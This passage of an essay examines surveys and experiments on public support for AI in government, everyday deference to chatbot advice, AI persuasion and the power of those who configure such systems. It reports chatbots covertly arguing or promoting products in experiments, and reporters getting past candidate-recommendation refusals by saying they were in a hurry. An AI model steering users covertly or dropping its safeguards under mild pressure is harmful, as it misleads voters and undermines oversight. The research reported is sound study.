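| Britain, average support | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Japan, average support | 2.48 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible score to AI or robots taking decisions. Japanese respondents were less hostile and saw less difference between AI taking decisions and AI helping legislators. Support for both uses was below the midpoint of 3 in both countries, and almost half of British respondents did not support AI helping legislators at all. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that the public wants this help.

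The wording may have made the answers less favourable, since "robots" suggests a physical machine sitting in the House of Commons. Pickering and colleagues also excluded anyone who answered "don't know" or skipped a question used in the analysis, which removed about a quarter of the original British sample. Some of those people could have formed an opinion since. Still, the British result would look like support only if the wording explained a very large share of the hostility.

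König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked 1,115 Germans about six uses of AI that gave it increasing authority: routine paperwork, complex administrative tasks, informing decisions in ministries, assisting members of parliament, taking decisions in place of politicians, and standing for election. Support fell as AI's authority rose, and only routine paperwork scored above the midpoint of 3 out of 5. About 10 per cent of respondents gave replacing politicians a score of 3 or more, but this group includes people who were undecided.

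König expected people who favour government by experts to like AI as well, because both promise correct answers without political argument, but they were no keener on it than other people. It is therefore risky to predict attitudes to AI from the widespread support for human experts. A professor of agronomy who becomes agriculture minister is still a person whom journalists can question, which may be part of her appeal. Support for replacing politicians with AI was lower among people who valued pluralism and the right to contest decisions, and populists also seemed to oppose it. The people most open to it were those who thought any way of doing politics was acceptable as long as it gave citizens what they want.

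### Why some surveys find majorities for AI

A survey of almost 17,000 people in Canada and 15 European countries seems to contradict all this. In *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they accepted each of eight reasons for a government to use algorithms and AI to make decisions. A narrow majority, 55.6 per cent, accepted at least five. That share ranged from 44.3 per cent in France to 67.2 per cent in Italy.

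These respondents were thinking about a different kind of decision, one that applies rules someone else has made. The introduction to the questions described an algorithm that chooses whose tax return to audit, which small business gets a loan or who goes first in a hospital waiting room. König's respondents were also most comfortable with AI in this kind of work, so the two studies agree more than they appear to.

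Sidhu and colleagues also asked about reasons, which are easier to accept than the practice itself. Reducing fraud was an acceptable reason to 64 per cent and saving time to 47 per cent, but someone can accept fighting fraud as a reason and still not want a computer to accuse them of fraud. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2019 European survey in which people had to choose whether algorithms or humans should judge them, and only 16 per cent preferred algorithms, while 64 per cent preferred humans. However, Sidhu and colleagues counted everyone who was unsure as finding the reason unacceptable, so they were not trying to inflate support.

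People were also more divided than the averages suggest. Nineteen per cent accepted all eight reasons and another 19 per cent accepted none. People on the right were more willing to accept AI that saves money or time, and people on the left more willing to accept AI that prevents officials' biases. Older people accepted more of the reasons, although Pickering and colleagues found older people less willing to let AI take decisions for politicians. Perhaps age makes people more comfortable with AI handling paperwork but less comfortable with it making political decisions, though the two studies used such different questions that this is little more than a guess.

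Polls by IE University in Spain are now mainly of historical interest. In 2019, a quarter of people polled in seven European countries said they would let an AI "make important decisions about the running of the country". Two years later, the university asked whether countries should have fewer members of parliament and give the vacant seats to an AI. Approval in the EU countries it covered ranged from about 45 per cent in Germany and the Netherlands to 65 per cent in Spain. The second question combined two changes, so, as König points out, many of those who said yes may simply have wanted fewer politicians.

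### When the other party is in charge

Most of these surveys ask about politicians in general, but voters usually dislike some politicians much more than others. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (*Ad Machina*, 2025) suspected that people would find AI more attractive when the alternative was someone from the opposing party. In summer 2024, they surveyed about 2,500 Americans on whether they would support letting AI set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate.

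Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time of the experiment, had been appointed by President Trump, a Republican, and reappointed by President Biden, a Democrat. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell participants that either president had appointed him. Support for handing the decision to AI was higher among people told that a president from the other party had appointed Powell than among those told that a president from their own party had.

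DiGiuseppe and colleagues write that seeing Powell as an opponent raised support for AI by "over 45%". This is probably a percentage of a standard deviation, because the summary of DiGiuseppe's conference presentation of *Ad Machina* gives a figure of up to 60 per cent of a standard deviation. It is almost certainly not a rise of 45 percentage points.

Both numbers also apply only to the people whose view of Powell's politics changed because of what they had read. Many others would have ignored the message or already known the facts. Researchers estimate the effect on those who did change their minds by dividing the average effect on everybody by the share whose minds changed:

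effect on those who changed their minds = average effect ÷ share who changed their minds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the message raised average support by 0.12 of a standard deviation and changed how one person in four viewed Powell. The effect on those people would be 0.12 ÷ 0.25 = 0.48 of a standard deviation, four times the average. The estimate in the conference summary is also imprecise. It ranges from 27 to 94 per cent of a standard deviation, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

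This is good evidence that people sometimes want AI to decide because it would keep a political opponent from doing so. It is weaker evidence that they would replace elected politicians with AI, since the Federal Reserve's chair is already an unelected expert. The appeal also depends on AI looking neutral. Somebody would still have to tell the system how much lost output to tolerate to lower inflation, and if a president from the other party chose that person, the AI might look no better than Powell did.

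Interest rates may also be a favourable case for AI, because they sound technical. An AI that decided on abortion or immigration would have to take a side, and people on the other side would soon stop seeing it as neutral. The result would be more worrying for democracy if it also held for issues like these.

### More trust and less control

Someone can approve of what an AI system does for them and dislike what it does to their say in government. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested this in Britain. They began with principal–agent theory, which studies what happens when a principal, such as a client, gives a task to an agent, such as a lawyer, who knows more and whom the principal can't fully watch. They treat citizens as the ultimate principal and AI as an unusual agent, because it can fail citizens without having any interests of its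 own.

The researchers used the theory to identify three dangers. Citizens may be unable to understand how the system reaches its decisions, or to challenge a decision that is wrong. The government may also come to depend on the system so heavily that it can't stop using it, because it has lost the staff who used to do the work.

The 1,198 participants, recruited through Prolific to resemble the British population in age, sex and politics, each read three short texts about taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. For each subject, they read a randomly chosen version that described human officials doing the work, AI doing it with clear benefits, or AI doing it with the same benefits and one of the three dangers. After each text, participants said how much they trusted the government to act in citizens' interests and to make quick and good decisions. They also said how strongly they agreed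 that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that anonymous forces decide things that affect their lives.

The table shows the average sense of lost control, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants read | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
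| AI with benefits, but decisions are hard to understand | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but the government comes to depend on it | 5.43 |

When people read only about the benefits of AI, their trust in the government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, even though they felt less in control. This was true for decisions about taxes, welfare and bail. When they also read about one of the dangers, trust fell below its level under human officials, and roughly two-thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI.

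People can trust a government more while feeling less in control of it. A tax office that processes returns in a day is doing its job better, but taxpayers have no more influence over it than before and may have less. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", in which governments use more AI because of its early benefits, and people realise only later what they have lost.

Some of the reaction may have little to do with AI. No participants read a warning that human officials were impossible to challenge, or that the government had come to depend on a handful of consultants, and such warnings would probably have lowered trust too. The texts also mentioned no safeguards, such as a right of appeal to a person. The experiment therefore shows that people mind losing control when someone points it out, but not how much safeguards would reassure them.

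Participants had to be told about the dependence, and a government that introduces AI is unlikely to mention it when advertising shorter queues. Most people would then be like the participants who read only about the benefits, and their trust in the government would probably rise. Public approval in the first years would therefore be poor evidence that people had knowingly accepted the loss of control.

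### Choosing an AI and living with its decision

All of these studies asked people about imagined AI decisions. The experiment in *Ruled by robots* (2024) is useful because it examined both who people wanted to decide and how they felt about the decision. It concerned redistribution, meaning how to divide money among others, as governments do with taxes and social support.

Redistribution is a hard test for AI because there is no objectively correct way to redistribute money, and more computing power won't settle the question. Suppose two people work equally hard at a task, but one earns £30 and the other earns only £10 because of bad luck. Someone who thinks people should keep what they earn would leave the money where it is, while someone who thinks luck shouldn't count would give each of them £20.

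Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* reports that people tended to choose an AI over a human to make such moral decisions, but were happier when a human decided. The researchers had reasoned that people might see an algorithm trained on a lot of data about fairness as a better guide to society's shared ideas of fairness than any one person.

This result conflicts with the surveys in one respect, because people did hand a moral decision to a machine. But the stakes were those of an experiment, and participants were not giving up a vote. A citizen who can remove a government has more reason to keep human decision-makers than someone choosing between a stranger and an algorithm. The mismatch between choice and satisfaction is more important. If people can prefer AI beforehand and be less pleased with it afterwards, hypothetical questions are a poor guide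 to whether they would keep accepting its decisions. Voters who chose such a system might regret it, and would need a way to reverse the decision.

### Trust in the tool and in its makers

Much of the confusion about public opinion comes from treating four attitudes as one: trust in a chatbot, dislike of the company that makes it, distrust of politicians, and willingness to give AI authority. Without contradicting herself, a nurse might find a chatbot very helpful for explaining her tax return and believe the company's chief executive would readily sell her data. She might also have lost faith in her senator but still want people she can vote out to set the tax rates.

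The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues found that 55 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots, while about 34 per cent trusted AI companies. People may judge chatbots by the answers they get and companies by what they read in the news. But a company can change its chatbot at any time, so it is hard to see how anyone who distrusts the company could safely trust the chatbot with political decisions.

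Polls from 2026 show that most Americans lack confidence in technology company leaders. In November, 33 per cent of American adults had confidence in these leaders to act in the public's best interests, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026). Only 4 per cent had a great deal of confidence, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026). Elected officials did no better, at 32 per cent, while about 75 per cent of adults had confidence in the military and 71 per cent in the police. Americans who want to take power away from politicians therefore have no obvious reason to give it to technology executives, whom the public distrusts about as much.

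A CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 also found that a majority did not trust any of the executives listed to act responsibly on AI. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reports that distrust ranged from 65 per cent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 per cent for Alex Karp of Palantir. Forty per cent of respondents wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36 per cent wanted an independent expert body to do it, and only 8 per cent wanted no regulation. In Britain, TechRadar reports, 59 per cent of people had an unfavourable view of AI companies, a worse result than arms manufacturers received.

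Pickering and colleagues found that, in both Britain and Japan, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of AI that helps members of parliament. The most trusting Britons scored about 0.6 of a point higher on the five-point scale than the least trusting, other things being equal. More trusting people in Japan were also more willing to let AI take decisions for politicians, while in Britain trust made no clear difference to that. The study found no sign that people who distrust politicians are the ones who want AI to replace them.

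This seems at odds with the Federal Reserve experiment, where seeing the person in charge as an opponent made AI more attractive. The results may differ because of who people imagine is running the AI. Someone who distrusts the government as a whole has good reason to distrust any AI it buys, but someone who dislikes only the current office-holder may see AI as a way to bypass that person, especially when people aren't told who would control it.

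### How quickly the answers change

General attitudes to AI can move a lot in a few weeks. In early October 2026, 46 per cent of Americans had a favourable view of AI and 45 per cent an unfavourable one, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). A month earlier the figures were 42 and 51. Results also depend on how the question is worded. In another October poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

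Most of the research on giving AI authority is no longer recent. Sidhu and colleagues collected their answers in 2019 and 2020, König did his survey before ChatGPT existed, and the British, Japanese and Federal Reserve studies date from 2024. Many respondents in the earlier surveys had never talked to an AI, so the exact percentages from those surveys are out of date. The finding that people prefer AI to help rather than decide is more reliable, because it appeared in Germany before ChatGPT, in Britain and Japan in 2024, and in the latest Global Dialogue.

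Whether that preference lasts depends on the reason for it. Better AI will gradually win over people who refuse to let AI decide because they think it makes mistakes, but it mostly won't win over those who think humans should make the rules for humans. The latest Global Dialogue supports the second explanation, since most participants still refused when the organisers asked them to assume that AI was more accurate. But a hypothetical system is easy to refuse. The members of the imaginary legislature would probably have refused in the first year too, and by the fifth they were adopting the top-ranked draft every time.

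The Collective Intelligence Project also thinks attitudes to delegation may change, and warns that surrendering decisions to AI could become the default. Many Americans seem to have a similar worry. In the October poll, 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, including 55 per cent of Republicans and 68 per cent of Democrats.

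## How everyday reliance on AI advice becomes deference

Most people say they want AI to help with public decisions and humans to make them, but AI can go from helping to deciding without anyone choosing that. A voter might ask a chatbot what a school funding measure on her ballot would do. She gets an answer in ten seconds, checks it against the county's website, and finds that it is right. After two or three elections she no longer checks, and by then she also asks which candidate for county judge fits her views. A clerk at the county office might have the same experience with software that suggests which permits to approve. Both would then accept answers they used to weigh, as the members of the imaginary legislature do.

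Each step from relying on AI advice to deferring to it makes sense to the person taking it, so the process is hard to notice. The evidence is fairly good for the early steps but weakens as the habit moves from private life into government.

### The habit of leaving it to others

In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, Sorota argues that representative government has already trained citizens to defer. Voters state their preferences every few years, while officials, regulators and technical experts make the daily decisions. Sorota accepts that this "paradigm of deference" is sensible for questions like brain surgery, but thinks it also teaches people to leave moral questions, and questions about who gets what, to specialists. AI then makes deferring more convenient. He writes that in a busy government office, the algorithm's recommendation becomes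 the default and then the rule. Eventually the clerk seldom overrides it, partly because the office discourages doing so and partly because the clerk has forgotten how.

Sorota plausibly argues that elections teach people to defer, but offers little evidence for it. If elections did this, we would expect citizens of well-functioning democracies to favor expert rule more than people elsewhere do, but the World Values Survey found that they favor it less. This objection isn't decisive, because the survey measured what people say they want, and people can stop reading ballot measures without wanting experts to rule.

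Voters also have a kind of control over representatives that users lack over chatbots, a difference the essay barely discusses. A voter who leaves a decision to her senator can help vote the senator out, but switching to another chatbot doesn't change the answers everyone else gets.

### Use without much trust

Americans are using AI more without trusting it more. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, 51 per cent said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. Only 21 per cent thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier.

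People can sensibly use a source they half trust if they check what it tells them, so this may not be the "striking" contradiction that one of the university's professors called it. Checking is hard, though. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a summer poll by a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, 46 per cent of Americans expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, but only 20 per cent said it was easy to verify whether AI's information was accurate.

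Fewer people use AI for politics. In an AP-NORC poll from late September, about 21 per cent of adults had used AI, or planned to, for information about a candidate or ballot issue, and 12 per cent for information on how to vote (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). In March, 56 per cent of respondents to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) said they never used chatbots for information about politics, and 63 per cent were uncomfortable letting one help them choose a candidate.

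Undecided voters seem the least interested in asking chatbots about candidates. According to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 9 per cent of voters who were undecided about Congress said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15 per cent of those voting for Democrats and 17 per cent of those voting for Republicans. This limits how many votes a chatbot could change at the top of the ballot. The limit matters less in lower races, such as county judge, where even a loyal party voter may know nothing about the candidates.

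NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and he named issues to compare, such as immigration. Johnson seems to have deferred little, because he supplied the values and asked for facts, which is roughly the division of labour that Dahl wanted between citizens and specialists. But ChatGPT chose which facts to mention. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select facts that support the way a voter already leans, so that people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

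### Why people stop checking

A simple calculation shows why checking might decline even among careful people. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the cost to the user of acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking it. Checking is worth the trouble when

p × L > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong registration deadline would cause a voter as much trouble as losing 100 minutes, and that looking up the right one takes 8 minutes.

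| Chance the answer is wrong | Expected cost of not checking | Worth checking? | Voters who act on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 33 minutes | Yes | None |
| 1 in 10 | 10 minutes | Yes, just | None |
| 1 in 20 | 5 minutes | No | 5 in 100 |

The most accurate chatbot in the table misleads the most voters, because it is the only one accurate enough that people stop checking its answers. Not checking is reasonable for each voter, since it saves them time on average. But more accurate AI does not necessarily reduce the number of people who act on mistakes.

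Politics makes this worse because each voter loses little by being wrong. A single vote almost never decides an election, so people have less reason to check a claim about a candidate than advice about a rash. Yet the harm to the public could be large if thousands of people accept the same false claim. Voters who ask the same chatbot may all make the same mistake, whereas those who ask their neighbours make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

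A Pew study that Sorota cites offers the best evidence that people check less when AI gives them an answer. When Google put an AI summary above its search results, users opened far fewer links and often ended their search there. But some of them may have needed only a simple fact, and opening a link doesn't mean that a user checked the answer.

Voters also have to guess p, and may guess badly. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on tests of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three,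 Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had partly used an interface for software developers. The testers said they had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Either way, a voter who had only asked Claude about recipes could not have guessed the figure of one in three.

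Chatbots' refusals don't provide much protection either. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York, and all declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list that matched their politics, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave one. Being in a hurry is probably the most common reason to want such a list, so ordinary users could get past a refusal the same way.

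An accurate answer can also mislead. Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) describes a Californian ballot measure on campaign finance that Claude summed up as giving candidates more choices about funding. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money in politics. Fact-checking would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what matters. David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, advises voters to put the same question to several models and compare the answers, though this helps less when the models all miss the same thing.

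All these figures should be compared with what voters would do otherwise. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time when reporters asked about them. One expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters won't spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. He said he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot a year earlier, but AI tools have become more accurate. Relying on a chatbot that is usually right is an improvement for someone who would otherwise vote for whichever name sounded familiar. But it is still deference, and it makes the person dependent on whatever shapes the chatbot's answers.

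### How well AI persuades

If people come to rely on AI's answers, it matters how much those answers can change their minds. In 2024, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues concluded in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that AI could cheaply write political messages about as persuasive as those written by humans. AI has since become clearly better than humans at persuading people in text conversations.

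*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The first set of conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have said in their place. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a non-political chat.

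| Who did the persuading | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

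The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a human's length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

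This is worryingly consistent with the decline in checking. Nobody can verify more than two claims a minute while keeping up a conversation, so people presumably take most claims on trust. They may feel they have weighed the arguments when they were mainly impressed by the number of them.

But most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States.

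### Eight weeks of hidden argument

These experiments put people into conversations with an AI that was openly trying to change their minds, which few people would choose in ordinary life. A more realistic worry is a chatbot that helps someone with recipes and spreadsheets for months and quietly argues for one side whenever politics comes up.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change the views of 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points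 for the open conversation.

This is reassuring about slow, hidden steering. If 21 per cent of voters used such a chatbot and it moved all of them 1 point in the same direction, the whole electorate would move by about 0.2 points, which would matter only in an extremely close race. The most likely reason for the weak effect is that people rarely talk to chatbots about economic policy. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a few remarks spread over two months will persuade less than a conversation full of claims. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument in everyday life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI is highly persuasive in the real world.

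The gap between 21 points and 1 may overstate the long-term difference. If the effect of the open conversation faded as much as it did in the British experiments, only about 3 of the 21 points would be left within a year. Nobody knows whether the effects of years of hidden argument would add up or fade just as quickly.

The result also covers only one kind of steering, in which the chatbot had to argue people out of an opinion they already held. That is about the hardest kind of persuasion. Someone choosing a county judge often has no prior opinion, so shopping may be a closer comparison. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that was secretly promoting certain titles. About 61 per cent chose a promoted book, well above the share when the books appeared in search results or in a chat without active persuasion.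 Fewer than one in five noticed any persuasion, and fewer than one in ten did when the chatbot also tried to hide its intentions.

Hidden steering probably works best where people care least, know least and have to choose soon, as in the bottom half of many American ballots. Choosing an unknown candidate does differ from choosing an e-book, since voters can use party labels as a guide. But the eight-week experiment did not test what happens when a chatbot leaves an option out altogether. Even voters who can resist an argument for a candidate can't consider one they have never heard of.

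Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Someone who defers doesn't inspect the reasons. A chatbot with no political aims could therefore gain a great deal of authority without persuading anyone, if people stopped asking for its reasons.

### Officials and the fear of blame

An official who follows bad advice can harm thousands of people, far more than a voter who wastes one vote. Sorota points to the Netherlands, where the government used automated systems to monitor welfare benefits with little human involvement. More than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud, and the scandal helped bring down the government in 2021. The case shows how much damage such a system can do, but it is weaker evidence of deference, because we can't tell from it which officials trusted the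 software and which were carrying out a harsh policy.

Better evidence comes from American courts, where some judges see a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk before they decide on bail. The economist Alex Albright studied such decisions in Kentucky and found that, in borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely. The advice therefore changes what judges do when they could go either way, but this finding doesn't show that they abandon firm opinions because of it. They may reasonably treat the recommendation as one more piece of information.

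Albright suspects that judges follow the recommendation because they expect to be blamed less if the decision turns out badly. The legal scholar Harry Surden describes the same incentive. If a judge releases a defendant with a high risk score and the defendant commits another crime, the judge has to explain why they went against a precise number on file. Following the score gives the judge a justification to cite. If this is right, officials might defer to AI even when they think it is mistaken.

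Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public assigns blame this way. Starting in 2021, they asked Americans to read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, and others that the judge had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Everyone then rated how much the judge was to blame.

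Among nearly 2,800 people, blame was higher for a judge who had used the algorithm than for one who had decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the scale if the judge had followed its advice and about 6 per cent if the judge had overruled it. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge. The differences were small, and they disappeared in a further experiment with new participants. They did not depend on whether the advice came from software or a person, and they did not affect whether participants would vote for the judge. There was some evidence that people thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm was neglecting the duty to use their own judgement.

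These findings undermine the idea that voters reward officials for deferring to a machine. But the experiments measured only what the public thinks, so they don't show that officials know this. A judge who wrongly expects the public to be unforgiving if she overrules a risk score has as much reason to follow it as one who is right. Officials also worry about employers and lawsuits. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told The New Yorker that he would be unlikely to overrule an AI's warning that a student might be suicidal, because he could be liable if the warning proved right. There was also some sign that people who trust experts blame a judge more for rejecting an algorithm's advice, so an official who answers mainly to such people may have good reason to be careful about rejecting it.

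If officials follow the software to avoid blame, a fairly simple remedy is to tell them that following it won't excuse them. That would have much less effect on clerks who follow it because they have 80 files to finish by Friday. The evidence on legislators is even thinner, partly because there is no record of what a member who adopts a recommendation would have done without it.

### From private habit to public authority

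The step from private habit to political deference is the least certain. Sorota expects that people who let machines decide small things will "struggle to reassert control" over large ones. He compares them to Soviet citizens who, after decades of bureaucratic rule, found it hard to take part when Mikhail Gorbachev opened up public debate in the 1980s. But those citizens had lived under a dictatorship that punished dissent, so their experience may not apply to people who ask a chatbot to plan dinner.

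So far, using AI more has not made Americans more willing to let it operate without oversight. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share using AI for research rose from 37 to 51 per cent over a year, while the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 per cent. About eight in ten Americans say it is highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). When Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81 per cent still wanted both AI and humans to read them, and only 3 per cent would rely on AI alone.

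These are opinions, though, and the danger comes from what people do. Officials may also not pick up the habit from private life at all. Their employers buy the software and set the workload, so a government could become dependent on AI without its citizens doing so, or the reverse.

A modest extension of the eight-week experiment could test part of this. Researchers could give some people a normal chatbot for a year, ask a comparable group to do without one, and then show everyone a summary of a ballot measure with an error planted in it. If the chatbot users caught the error less often, that would be the first real sign that the private habit carries over. A similar test could give officials case files with a wrong recommendation attached and compare how many overrule it at the start and end of the year.

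## How delegated decisions give power to those who run the AI

When an official stops overruling an AI system, the people who set it up gain much of the power the official gives up, perhaps without noticing. A clerk who has the imaginary legislature's system rank cheaper drafts higher may consider this a technical setting, but the clerk has made budget policy if members adopt the top-ranked draft every time.

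An operator is anyone who commissions, configures or runs such a system, whether a minister, an agency, a contractor or the company that trained the model. In the imaginary legislature, operators could shape the result at six points:

- They choose the objective. Ranking drafts by cost instead of by how many people they help can change the winner without making any forecast less accurate.
- They choose the data. If the system has good records on cities and poor ones on villages, a draft that harms villages may look harmless.
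- They choose the options, because the system ranks only the drafts that somebody enters.
- They decide who sees the results. If party leaders get the full ranking and other members get only the top draft, only the leaders know how close the runner-up came.
- They decide who can override the system and how much trouble it takes. Members who have to justify every departure in writing will depart from the ranking less often.
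- They settle who answers for errors. The vendor's contract may exclude liability, while the members say they relied on the vendor.

An operator could also train a system to serve them secretly, which would be harder to detect than any of these choices.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six government AI systems, in countries including the United States and China, through ten stages from the first idea to the present. They found features that help authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies. One is that the staff who use a system often don't follow the rules for checking it, which makes human oversight ineffective. All six systems are used for work such as surveillance or predictive policing, so the study is weak evidence of how common the problem is in ordinary administration.

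### Choosing the winner by choosing the order

An operator can decide an outcome without changing anybody's mind or miscounting a vote. Suppose three legislators must choose between drafts A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever draft wins, a majority prefers another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

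Now suppose the chair holds two votes, one between two of the drafts and one between the winner and the remaining draft.

| First vote | Draft that waits | Winner if members vote for the draft they prefer | Winner if members think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

If members vote for the draft they prefer each time, the draft held back for the last vote always wins. A chair who wants C can therefore decide the result without voting, by putting A against B first. A wins that vote and then loses to C.

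Members can resist by thinking ahead. When A meets B first, the first member can see that A would then lose to C, the draft she likes least, so she does better to vote for B, which then beats C. But the order still determines the winner, as the last column shows, so a chair who expects members to think ahead only has to pick a different order. Thinking ahead also requires members to know the whole order and one another's preferences.

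Software that compares 40 drafts in pairs and discards the losers must also compare them in some order, and members who see only the final ranking can't adjust to that order. Giving each draft a single score avoids the problem, because scores can't form a cycle, but it gives the power to whoever decides what the score measures.

The order of the votes affects the result only when preferences form a cycle. If the third member ranked the drafts C, B, A, then B would beat both A and C and win in any order. But an operator who controls the list of options can change the result even without a cycle. If the operator leaves B off the list, C beats A by two votes to one. Members therefore have more reason to worry about who draws up the shortlist than about the order of the votes.

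### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Procurement is how a state buys goods and services, usually through tenders in which companies submit competing bids. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Diella was already a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) had built it with Microsoft's help and launched it there in January.

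Diella's title suggested far more authority than the system had. The presidential decrees that appointed Rama and his cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* reports that he also said the government was not delegating the responsibility to govern or to take final decisions. Diella would process data and give fast answers, which he said it did better than people.

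Rama had a reasonable argument for using software. He calls Albania, which has about 2.3 million people, "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone and fair treatment is hard to guarantee. Software has no family ties to bidders and can, in principle, apply the same rule to every bid.

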